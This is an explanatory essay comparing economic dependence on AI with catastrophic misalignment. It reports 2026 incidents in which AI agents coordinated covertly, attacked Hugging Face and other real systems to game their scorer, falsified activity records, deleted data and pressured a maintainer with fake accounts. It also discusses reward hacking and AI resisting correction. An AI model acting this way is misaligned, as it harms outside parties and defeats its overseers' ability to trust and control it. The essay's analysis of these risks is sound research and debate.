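# Is economic dependence on AI a bigger risk than catastrophic misalignment?

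## What the two risks are and what "bigger" means

Artificial intelligence poses two dangers that call for opposite responses. Economies may come to rely on AI so heavily that losing it would cause serious harm. People may also build AI systems whose goals differ from their own, and then find that they can no longer correct or stop them. A government faces both dangers at once when it learns that widely used AI models may be unsafe. It can order the models shut off and accept the harm to everyone who works with them, or leave them running and accept the danger.

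Some people think economic dependence is the pressing problem because it already exists. Others give priority to loss of control because it could be catastrophic and permanent. A third group thinks this is a false choice because dependence is one way people would lose control.

The United States government faced a small version of the choice in June 2026. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to cut off every foreign national from its flagship models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers worldwide, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*. The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that let users scan software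 for security holes. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and rival models had it too. Digital Journal's *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) described a wave of protest. The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

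This was an easy case in some ways. The government feared what people might do with the models, rather than what the models might do on their own, and customers could use other models during the shutdown, which lasted about three weeks. In a harder case, every leading model would have the same fault in its goals, and hospitals and banks would no longer employ anyone who could do the work without AI.

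### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals, or behaving in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. It can be harmless. Researchers once trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal from good training data, an error researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Misalignment can also arise because people reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. Both examples come from *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

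Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter greatly. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, so an early chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user does not count. They think loss of control would happen only if AI systems were able to undermine human control and tended to do so, and people deployed them where they could do real damage.

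Misalignment makes the harmful tendency more likely, but a system can be misaligned and still under control, as Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They add that researchers dispute whether any safeguards could contain a very capable misaligned system. Control can also fail without misalignment. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) count ordinary malfunctions among the possible triggers. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Bengio and colleagues call it "passive" loss of control when over-reliance on AI erodes human control. The two risks overlap in passive loss of control, which is also the starting point for the idea of gradual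 disempowerment, where people lose influence in small steps as AI replaces their participation.

Catastrophic misalignment is misalignment that leads to mass death, extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Some of these outcomes are worse than others. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but civilisation could recover, and existential if civilisation could not recover. Permanent loss of control counts as catastrophic misalignment even if nobody dies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes such futures in a footnote. They range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, with no way out.

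### Three kinds of economic dependence

Economic dependence on AI means that withdrawing it would cause large losses. Heavy use alone doesn't create it. An office that drafts all its letters with a chatbot but could go back to templates tomorrow depends on AI very little. Substitutability, the ease with which another AI system, older software or people could take over the work, reduces dependence. So does a fallback, a tested way of carrying on when the usual AI is unavailable.

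Financial dependence works through investment and share prices. AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on data centres, as Bengio and colleagues note, and investors get that money back only if customers keep buying more AI. A retired couple may never have opened a chatbot, but their pension fund may hold shares in chip makers and data-centre owners. If those shares lost half their value, the couple would put off buying a new car, and so would many households like theirs. Economists call this change in spending a wealth effect.

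Operational dependence concerns services that run on AI. Any company that had built a product on Fable 5 faced this problem on Friday, 12 June 2026. It needed to know whether another model could do the job by Monday, whatever happened to share prices.

Human dependence is the loss of skills that people no longer practise. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced. This is a single study over a short period, and they acknowledge that research on the subject is young. But doctors are usually the fallback when diagnostic software fails, and a hospital may find them slightly worse at unaided diagnosis than they were before. People may also get worse at catching the AI's errors. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion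 when doing so took extra effort.

None of this requires an AI system to misbehave, so Grey and Segerie class overdependence as a systemic risk, one that comes from the way AI fits into society, and treat it separately from misalignment. A misaligned system does harm while it runs, whereas dependence mostly does harm when the AI or its funding stops. That can happen without a government order, for example if a supplier goes bankrupt or a data centre loses power.

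### Three ways of pulling back

"Pulling back from AI" can mean slowing the development of new models, ending the data-centre build-out, or withdrawing AI already in use. These would hurt different people by very different amounts.

If developers slowed their work on frontier models, the most capable at any given time, every existing service could keep running on its current models. Investors who had bet on faster progress would lose money. Pacing, which several people in the industry called for in 2026, is a version of this slowdown intended to let safety work keep up. An end to the build-out would hurt construction firms, chip makers and shareholders much more. Existing data centres would stay open, though AI would probably become more expensive if demand kept rising. Of the three, only withdrawal takes away something people use today, so only withdrawal directly exposes operational dependence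 and lost skills. The June order was a narrow withdrawal.

The benefits also differ. Withdrawing a dangerous model that is already in use addresses a problem that slower development can't, but it does nothing about the next dangerous model.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing withdrawal of the AI already in use with slower development of new models. Somebody who proposes slower development gets an answer about hospitals shutting down, and somebody who warns about hospitals gets an answer about models that nobody has built yet. "We can't pull back now" might be true of withdrawal but false of slower development, and a person with good evidence that we can't withdraw AI can easily believe it also shows that we can't slow development.

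### Five senses of "bigger"

People who agree on all these definitions can still misunderstand each other, because one risk can be bigger than another in at least five senses. It can be more likely, more harmful, sooner, harder to reverse, or easier to reduce with a little more effort.

Probability is the hardest to estimate. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and a model's ability to copy itself. They assessed how well each study measured what it was meant to measure and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory, and concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible". This describes the strength of the evidence, which mostly points towards the risk but comes largely from artificial settings. They give no probability, so the phrase doesn't mean "unlikely". The review also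 covered only models released up to mid-2025, which are well behind those in use at the end of 2026. Bengio and colleagues found that experts disagree too, with some considering loss of control implausible and others taking human extinction seriously as an outcome.

Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control scenarios separately by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). In what they call bounded loss of control, the damage is great but people can still contain it, though this may take great effort and expense. In strict loss of control, the harm is as severe and permanent as possible, as in their example of extinction.

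The same distinction applies to dependence. A financial crash can be severe but pass within a few years, while the loss of a skill may look trivial for a decade and then take a generation to repair because the people who could have taught it have retired. So dependence is not always reversible, though nothing about it is as final as extinction. Grey and Segerie point out that humanity cannot learn from an existential mistake, so any precautions have to come before it.

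If one danger could arrive sooner, that is a reason to focus on it, but a weaker reason if the later danger takes longer to prepare for. Bengio and colleagues think that managing loss of control could take substantial advance preparation.

In the last sense, the bigger risk is the one where another million dollars or another researcher would do more good. A modest danger with a cheap remedy can rank above an enormous one that nobody knows how to reduce. The answer also depends on what else the money achieves. Uuk and colleagues observe that testing whether a model can persuade people or copy itself also helps against deliberate misuse, so a regulator gets two benefits from the same spending.

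Which risk is bigger can depend on the sense of "bigger", as an example with invented numbers shows. An official puts the chance of a severe AI-related slump in the next ten years at 30%, and the chance of catastrophic misalignment at 1%. She expects any slump to come within three years, and thinks the country would recover in another four. Any catastrophe would come later. It would kill a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, and might leave the survivors unable to regain control. Dependence is then the more probable and more immediate risk, while misalignment is more harmful and harder to reverse. Misalignment very likely also has the larger expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, since 1% of 800 million is eight million deaths. The official might spend her next million dollars on hospital drills if no hospital has ever practised working without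 AI, and on safety research if they all have. Two people who accepted all her estimates could still disagree about which risk is bigger because they meant different things by the word.

### Early statements of both worries

Both worries predate today's AI. Samuel Butler warned in the nineteenth century that machines might gain mastery over people, notably in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took up Butler's warning in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he cited a program that learned to play checkers and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He worried that if a machine acts faster than people can follow, they may not know until too late when to turn it off. He imagined a bottle factory programmed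 for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped. Wiener argued that before starting such a machine, people need to check that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want and not just something similar. Researchers now call this the alignment problem.

The worry about dependence has a much less respectable source: Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. He described people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions worked out better. Nobody would hand over power and no machine would seize it, but society would drift into relying on the machines until people were "so dependent on them that turning them off would amount to suicide". Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, was troubled by the passage when he read it in 1998, quoted in a preprint of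 a book by Ray Kurzweil. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) called the bombings murderous and, in his view, criminally insane, but admitted that he saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage. Wiener's factory owner doesn't know that he should stop the machine, whereas people in Kaczynski's society might know that they should but be too dependent on the machines to do it.

Joy's remedy, which he called relinquishment, was to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous by giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He was encouraged that the United States had unilaterally abandoned biological weapons, but conceded that restraint would be harder to verify in technologies with so many commercial uses. In the terms used above, he wanted to halt development before the dependence formed. That does not help a society that already relies on its machines,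 which is the situation Kaczynski described.

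## The case that economic dependence is the more pressing danger

Kaczynski imagined a society that depended on its machines too much to turn them off. Some people in business and government now describe the United States in nearly the same way, and conclude that AI development has to continue. Others fear the same dependence and conclude that people should limit it now, while they still can. Both groups think a takeover by misaligned AI is less urgent because they consider it either unlikely or distant.

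### Why some people think stopping would be the disaster

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026. That May he wrote on X that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". By his count, AI had supplied 75% of economic growth in the first quarter. *Trump's former AI czar says the quiet part out loud* (Bove, 2026) reports that American employers added only 156,000 jobs in 2025, and would have cut jobs overall without hiring in health care. If a government stopped data-centre construction in a job market that weak, the electricians who lost their jobs might struggle to find others.

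"Halting" goes too far. The economy grew by 2% in that quarter, so by Sacks's figure it would still have grown by half a percent without AI. And the growth came from investment in things like computers and software, so it is a reason to worry about ending the build-out. It is a weaker reason to worry about slowing the development of new models, and it is no evidence of what would happen if hospitals lost the AI they already use.

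Other investors make similar arguments. Marc Andreessen warned a Federal Reserve conference in November that regulation could limit AI's economic impact, according to *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026). Chamath Palihapitiya worried that excessive restrictions would drive investment out of the country, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), interviewer John Collison asked whether the big risk was really that people would slow AI down and miss out on the welfare it could have brought. The point was personal for Amodei, because members of his family had died of diseases that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

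The forum essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* develops this into a full argument. It says that pausing AI is a growing exception to supporting technology in general, though people who want a pause often describe it as a single exception. Simple growth models predict that AI able to substitute for human labour would raise growth rates tenfold or more, and nearly all growth would then come from AI. Pausing AI today would therefore be like pausing electricity in 1880, which would have held back most later technologies.

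The losses could be large. An economy that grows at 2% a year instead of 5% ends up about a quarter smaller after ten years. But missing out on that growth is different from losing something people already rely on. Hardly anyone depended on electricity in 1880, so a pause that year would have harmed people then very little, even though it would have harmed people in 1920 a great deal. The comparison therefore supports going ahead with AI for its benefits, but it does not show that economies are already too dependent on AI to slow down.

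The economic cost of slowing AI development also depends on whether growth comes from better models or from wider use of existing ones. A commenter on the essay predicted that growth would rise comfortably above 5% a year even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving in 2027, because companies would still be adapting it to robots and other uses. The essayist was very sceptical, because the best-known pause proposals would limit the supply of AI chips, which robot makers also need for training. Neither had data to settle the question. If the commenter is right, slowing frontier development would cost the economy much less than the electricity comparison suggests.

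The essay's conclusion also rests on an unusual view of what people stand to lose. Its author expects humans and AI to coexist peacefully, but he also thinks the interests of future digital minds count, and he is happy to risk the world we know for progress. Someone could accept everything he says about growth and still think that risk is not worth taking.

Sacks discounts takeover because he sees little evidence for it. He has called AI "the new climate change", meaning a supposedly imminent catastrophe that people use to justify government intervention, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. He added that he was open to evidence and accepted that some frontier models raise serious cybersecurity concerns. In August 2025 he had argued that models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them heavily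 and check their output, as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. This is a weak reason for confidence, because training can give a model the wrong objective, as it did with the coin-collecting agent.

By September 2026 Sacks was telling Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to. He objected to their accompanying requests for an exemption from antitrust law and a government approval process that would override product liability, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. That month Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, similarly said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt it was out of control, though he dismissed predictions that AI could end the world as "not grounded in science". Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise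 on-stage call*, notes that Nvidia has an enormous stake in AI's success.

Sacks's advice in September seems inconsistent with his warning in May. If stopping progress would halt the economy, he should be alarmed when two of the leading developers consider slowing down. He could plausibly answer that other companies would keep building and investing, but then the economy depends on AI investment as a whole and could withstand slower progress at the frontier.

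### Why others want to limit dependence now

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), the philosopher Daniel Dennett thought people would overestimate how much their tools understood and give them authority far beyond their competence. He was not much worried that superior machines would seize power from people.

For two decades, for example, companies have used software that ranks job applicants by the words in their applications. It cut costs, but it favoured people with conventional careers who resembled the managers doing the hiring. Rosalie Day, who co-founded a company that supplies software for clinical research, says nobody questioned how it worked. In *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, a collection of expert essays from Imagining the Digital Future, she compares it to a toddler's shape-sorting toy. The problem arose because employers gave the software a job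 it couldn't do well, not because it was clever or out of control. Any employers that have since dismissed their recruiters will find it harder to take the job back.

Toby Walsh, a computer scientist, worries that people will lose the ability to think for themselves. The columnist Donovan Jackson (2026) reports this concern in *Some AI risks more subtle than others* and also tells the story of Gordon Cooper, an astronaut whose spacecraft developed electrical faults in orbit in 1963. Cooper drew lines on the window with a grease pencil, lined them up with the stars, timed the rockets with his wristwatch and landed safely with guidance from the ground. He could take over when the equipment failed because he had learned to do the job without it.

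The evidence that AI erodes thinking in general is still thin. Maggie Jackson, who writes about attention, cites a 2025 MIT study in which students who used chatbots produced bland, similar prose that they didn't really remember. She also notes that frequent AI users often score lower on tests of critical thinking. But the students barely wrote their essays, so forgetting them doesn't show that they had become worse at writing. The lower test scores could mean that AI weakens critical thinking, or that people who already think less critically use AI more. The study of doctors who became worse at finding tumours is better evidence, because it measured the same skill before and after they began using AI.

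Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, asks who will control the people who control AI, and describes the danger as "Humans vs Humans". *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores what could happen if AI came to perform as well as any human across a wide range of mental work.

In his scenario, governments that are desperate for growth and afraid of foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, and the companies use the advantage to absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics. Eventually a few firms, mostly in the United States and China, supply something that every other business needs. They could then cut off a company they disliked or, in effect, go on strike against an entire country. Anthropic's foreign customers experienced something like this in June 2026, although a government ordered that cut-off.

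Carvalho also expects democratic institutions to weaken. Wealthy and powerful people have always needed other people's labour, which has given them a reason to support things like public education. If AI and robots did the work, they would lose that reason and have little incentive to pay a basic income to everyone who had lost a job.

Human skills could also collapse. Economists usually expect displaced workers to move into whatever work they are still relatively good at, but Carvalho doubts they would stay good at it. A student who expects AI to outdo her may not spend six years learning a profession. The next student would then have fewer successful professionals to learn from, and AI would overtake people partly because their skills had declined.

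Carvalho thinks that in the worst case, output would shrink and most of humanity would be impoverished and possibly killed. He calls this a tail risk, an extreme outcome with a low probability, and accepts that AI progress might slow down enough to prevent it. His argument shows that an economic disaster could be as bad as an AI takeover, but gives no reason to think it more likely.

Carvalho wrote in January 2025 that the need for growth would lead governments to free AI companies from ordinary rules, and Sacks later defended a largely deregulatory policy on the ground that growth depended on AI. Both men put great weight on competition, but Sacks thinks AI companies already compete vigorously, while Carvalho thinks competition could disappear unless governments protect it. Carvalho concedes that his scenario of a few dominant firms fails if rivals can catch up cheaply, though he says institutions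 could still weaken and skills could still collapse.

Some people on AI-safety forums argue that a fall in labour participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, is likelier and more consequential than an AI takeover. They expect AI to displace workers faster than new jobs appear. Wages and tax revenue would fall, and governments would become less stable just when they had the most to deal with. The jobs might also be hard to restore. If an insurer replaces 400 claims handlers with AI, most of the handlers will have retired or found other work within a few years. If the AI then fails, the insurer will have few people left who know how to process a claim.

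Mass unemployment may well be more likely than an AI takeover, since much less has to go wrong. It is harder to argue that it is also the more consequential risk. Suppose, for illustration, that mass unemployment has a 50% chance of happening and would kill 50 million people, while a takeover has a 0.5% chance and would kill five billion. The expected loss is 25 million deaths in both cases, even though 50 million is a lot of deaths to attribute to unemployment. Unemployment would have to stay very high for years, and governments would have to fail to support people. Economists disagree about how deadly unemployment is, and some have found that death rates fall during recessions.

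### The argument in steps

People who want to limit dependence give different reasons, but most of them could accept this argument:

1. AI can do serious economic harm without malfunctioning and without being cleverer than people.
2. The harm has already begun, so we can observe it.
3. It grows each time somebody decides to adopt AI.
4. We already know policies that would reduce it.
5. We should therefore deal with it before a takeover, which nobody has observed and nobody knows how to prevent.

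By definition, dependence requires no malfunction, but whether AI can do serious harm at its present level is an empirical question. The hiring software shows that crude systems can treat people unfairly on a large scale. The disaster Carvalho describes would require AI as capable as humans.

The claim that we can observe the harm is also empirical, and it is only partly true so far. We can see how much companies invest in AI and how many people use it, but the harm itself is mostly a prediction about what would happen if the AI or the money stopped. Still, it is familiar enough to worry people. The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who considers extinction a serious risk, told Fortune (2025) that most fears about AI concern immediate harms such as cheating, bias and job loss. People may still underestimate their own exposure. Carvalho cites a 2023 survey in which 62% of respondents expected AI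 to have a major impact on the workforce but only 28% expected it to affect their own job.

Adopting AI increases dependence when it removes the alternative. A hospital that buys diagnostic software but keeps its radiologists in practice can still manage without the software. If it dismisses them, it saves money but becomes dependent, and so does a nearby hospital that used to borrow them in emergencies. Because the first hospital considers its own savings and not its neighbour's loss, a series of sensible decisions could leave a whole region with too few radiologists to take over if the software fails. Researchers would have to measure how often employers actually dismiss the people who could take over.

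Hospitals can rehearse working without AI, governments can enforce competition law, and professions can require their members to practise unaided. These measures are familiar, which is an advantage over trying to align a system whose goals nobody can inspect reliably. But they can still fail. No one has yet tried competition law against an industry like the one Carvalho imagines, and unaided practice takes time that employers may not want to pay for.

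The conclusion is a judgement about priorities. Someone can accept every claim about dependence and still put misalignment first because its worst outcome is permanent.

Sacks and his allies would agree that economies rely more on AI with every year of adoption, but their answer is to keep adopting it. This avoids the cost of stopping this year but makes stopping next year more expensive. It would be a good policy if nobody ever needed to stop. But if there is a fair chance that someone will, this growing reliance is a reason to slow down early.

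### Would economies simply recover?

Economies have survived crashes and the collapse of whole industries. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) criticises people who subtract data-centre construction from recent growth and assume nothing would replace it. Electricians who weren't wiring data centres would probably be wiring something else.

This is a strong reply to Sacks. His side can answer that workers and money take time to move, especially when few employers are hiring, and that two bad years would still do harm. That is a fair argument for slowing down gradually, but it doesn't show that the economy could never adjust.

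The objection is weaker against people who worry about skills and power. The futurist Jamais Cascio, writing for Imagining the Digital Future, says that resilience depends on backup capacities and on people who know how a system works and how it might fail. An electrician can take his skills to another building site, but the insurer's claims department can't recover in the same way if nobody remembers how to handle claims. Cascio also expects that the biggest AI companies would survive a crash, while start-ups would disappear or be bought by the survivors. Everyone else might then depend on fewer suppliers.

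A society can also recover without everyone in it recovering. Carvalho gives the example of the samurai, who were among the most skilled swordsmen in the world but lost their position when conscripted peasants arrived with modern rifles. Japan later became an industrial power, but the samurai never regained that position.

### Does heavy use just show that AI is useful?

People use AI because it helps them, and an outsider who calls this dependence may be overlooking the benefits. Donovan Jackson points out that Charles Darwin and Robert Boyle could devote themselves to science because they were free of daily toil. AI might do the same for many more people. Jackson has a point, but Darwin's wealth freed him from earning a living, and he still did his own thinking. Whether AI helps people in the same way depends on which tasks they hand over to it.

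Popularity is also an unreliable sign of benefit, because companies design their products to be easy and pleasant to use. Maggie Jackson cites research in which people who asked flattering chatbots about personal conflicts became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted these chatbots more than neutral ones. Users may correct some of this themselves. Jackson thinks thoughtless adoption is common in the first years of a technology, and she finds it encouraging that universities are returning to oral and handwritten exams.

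Something can be useful and still create dependence. Hospitals rely on mains electricity to treat patients, so they keep generators in case it fails. People who want to limit dependence on AI can grant that it is just as useful and ask for the same precaution, which would mean keeping enough trained staff to carry on when AI is unavailable.

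## The case that losing control of AI deserves priority

Some people put the risk of losing control of AI first mainly because a society that did so might never get a second try, whereas a hospital whose generator fails during a power cut can buy a better one afterwards.

Paul Christiano argued for this view at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent a widely used method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*. He meant a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and said that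 a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody did.

Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosts the lectures, told the audience that he and his colleagues had always assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He now thinks that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to control it. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that Hinton compared controlling it to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult.

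Both men know the technology well, but so do other experts who consider loss of control implausible. So the case has to rest on the argument behind the warnings.

### How people could lose control for good

The argument is that AI may come to outperform people at most important work, such as scientific research, military planning and running companies. Developers train it by rewarding what scores well, which can differ from what people want. A capable system with the wrong aims would have reason to avoid correction. If it succeeded, people might never regain control.

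Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI is moving quickly towards the first step. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for alarm in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He fears that this feedback loop could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano points to the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a computer can often check the answer. It is harder to tell whether AI would run a company or fight a war better than people.

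Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that predictions of this kind combine a claim about where AI is heading with a claim about how fast and how far it will go. The case for prioritizing loss of control depends mostly on the first claim. If AI overtakes humans in 2045 instead of 2028, people will have more time to prepare for the same problem.

The evidence for the second step is strong. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a system earns a high score in a way nobody intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes two examples. Years ago, a game-playing agent learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing a boat race. More recently, an agent that OpenAI had asked to recreate a piece of software broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI tries to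 find and remove such loopholes, but the cheating has become more complex as the models have improved. However, a system that cheats at a task doesn't necessarily have any lasting aim of its own.

The third step doesn't require AI to hate anyone or fear death. A chess program protects its queen because it is more likely to win with one. In the same way, a system with almost any long-term aim would be more likely to achieve it if it kept running, gained access to more computers and stopped people from changing the aim. Wiener's bottle factory would have made more bottles if it could have locked its owner out. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different aims lead to the same intermediate goals.

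This is the weakest step. It assumes that a system has an aim that outlasts its current task and plans far enough ahead to treat correction as an obstacle. Most AI agents today work on a task until it ends. Developers might also manage to train systems that accept correction even when it gets in the way of their work.

The last step is more plausible than it looks to someone who already accepts the other three. If a system were better than people at most things that matter and used its abilities to stay in place, it is hard to see how people would remove it. Nobody has observed this, and by the time anyone did, it would be too late for the evidence to be useful.

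### The incidents of 2026

Until 2026, most evidence about loss of control came from artificial experiments. That year, AI agents broke into the systems of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack.

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of agents very difficult tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible, and meant to keep the agents offline and isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members at METR, which evaluates AI, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

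The agents were trying to cheat. They had quickly worked out the answers to their tasks, but their messages show that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers they had obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had obtained their answers, so the attack did nothing to improve their scores.

Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Others experimented with falsifying the records of what they had done, and about 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small falsifications. The agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer rather than escape human oversight. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, wrote in a summary with the same title that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

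OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It blamed the agents' cheating, their persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, their unauthorised messages and their readiness to adopt one another's goals. Elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the training had then reinforced it. This directly supports the second step of the argument, though OpenAI says only that the training may have contributed to what happened in July.

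The damage was modest. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and credentials for its internal systems. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026), they reached five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign that altered software had gone out to users. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company replaced the affected credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI says this did not affect its customers' data or its products. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the incident the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own.

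OpenAI was slow to understand what was going on. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month. In early July the company rebuilt the system the agents were using, for other reasons, and this wiped out their message board. The agents soon set up a new one. OpenAI didn't connect their activity to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

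METR's investigation was also limited. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, did not examine the earlier messages or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and had to use AI tools they describe as often unreliable for much of the analysis. OpenAI could remove information from their report before publication, but the investigators say that, except where they note it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

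The incident was Amodei's other reason for alarm. He accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he argues that a more capable group of agents with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that in six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet through a persistent network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be an economic disaster, but it shows how severe a loss of control could be more than how permanent, because people might still contain it by disconnecting and rebuilding machines.

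Anthropic also disclosed four incidents. It had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it concluded they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after being unable to abandon its task.

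Anthropic at first described the cases it knew about as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation it also blamed misalignment, because the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the targets were real, the model mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. But Anthropic found no sign in any of the four cases that the models had goals beyond the exercise, worked with other agents or tried to evade oversight.

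The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar problem on 28 July. It had run one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, and in ten of those runs an agent acted against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that this caused no real-world harm but was still serious.

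AISI's researchers then replayed the challenge in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A failure to recognise the harm therefore doesn't fully explain the attacks. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

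Christiano used the AISI case in Toronto as an example of an agent that treated people as obstacles. That is worrying, and it is part of what the third step predicts. But the person was a stranger who could veto some code, not someone trying to correct the agent or switch it off. Some of OpenAI's agents even ended their own runs to help the others, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive. The rebuilt message board is better evidence for the third step. OpenAI unknowingly removed something the agents found useful, and the agents put it back. A correction could fail in the same way even if no agent set out to resist it.

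Some critics think people describe these events in misleadingly human terms. Amodei wrote of a "fanatically devoted collective", and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of "secret AI civilizations". Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorses a complaint about Patel's language by Anil Seth, who studies consciousness. Seth accepts that the agents did "unexpectedly bad things" and that companies need much better ways to contain them. OpenAI's account partly supports the critics, since its agents often got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests. But the argument for loss of control is about what systems do, and seven hundred agents can break into a company whether or not they feel devotion.

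### Why permanent harm comes first

People can put loss of control first and still accept that a recession is more likely, because recessions end. After the 2008 financial crisis, unemployment in the United States took years to fall, but it did fall, and governments wrote stricter rules for banks. If people lost control of AI permanently, they could not impose stricter rules on it afterward. Every later generation would also bear the loss, without having had any say in the decisions that led to it.

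A government can start paying unemployment benefits after a slump begins, but precautions against a permanent loss have to be in place before it happens, as Grey and Segerie noted. So someone who thinks an AI takeover is fairly unlikely could still want to spend heavily now on preventing one.

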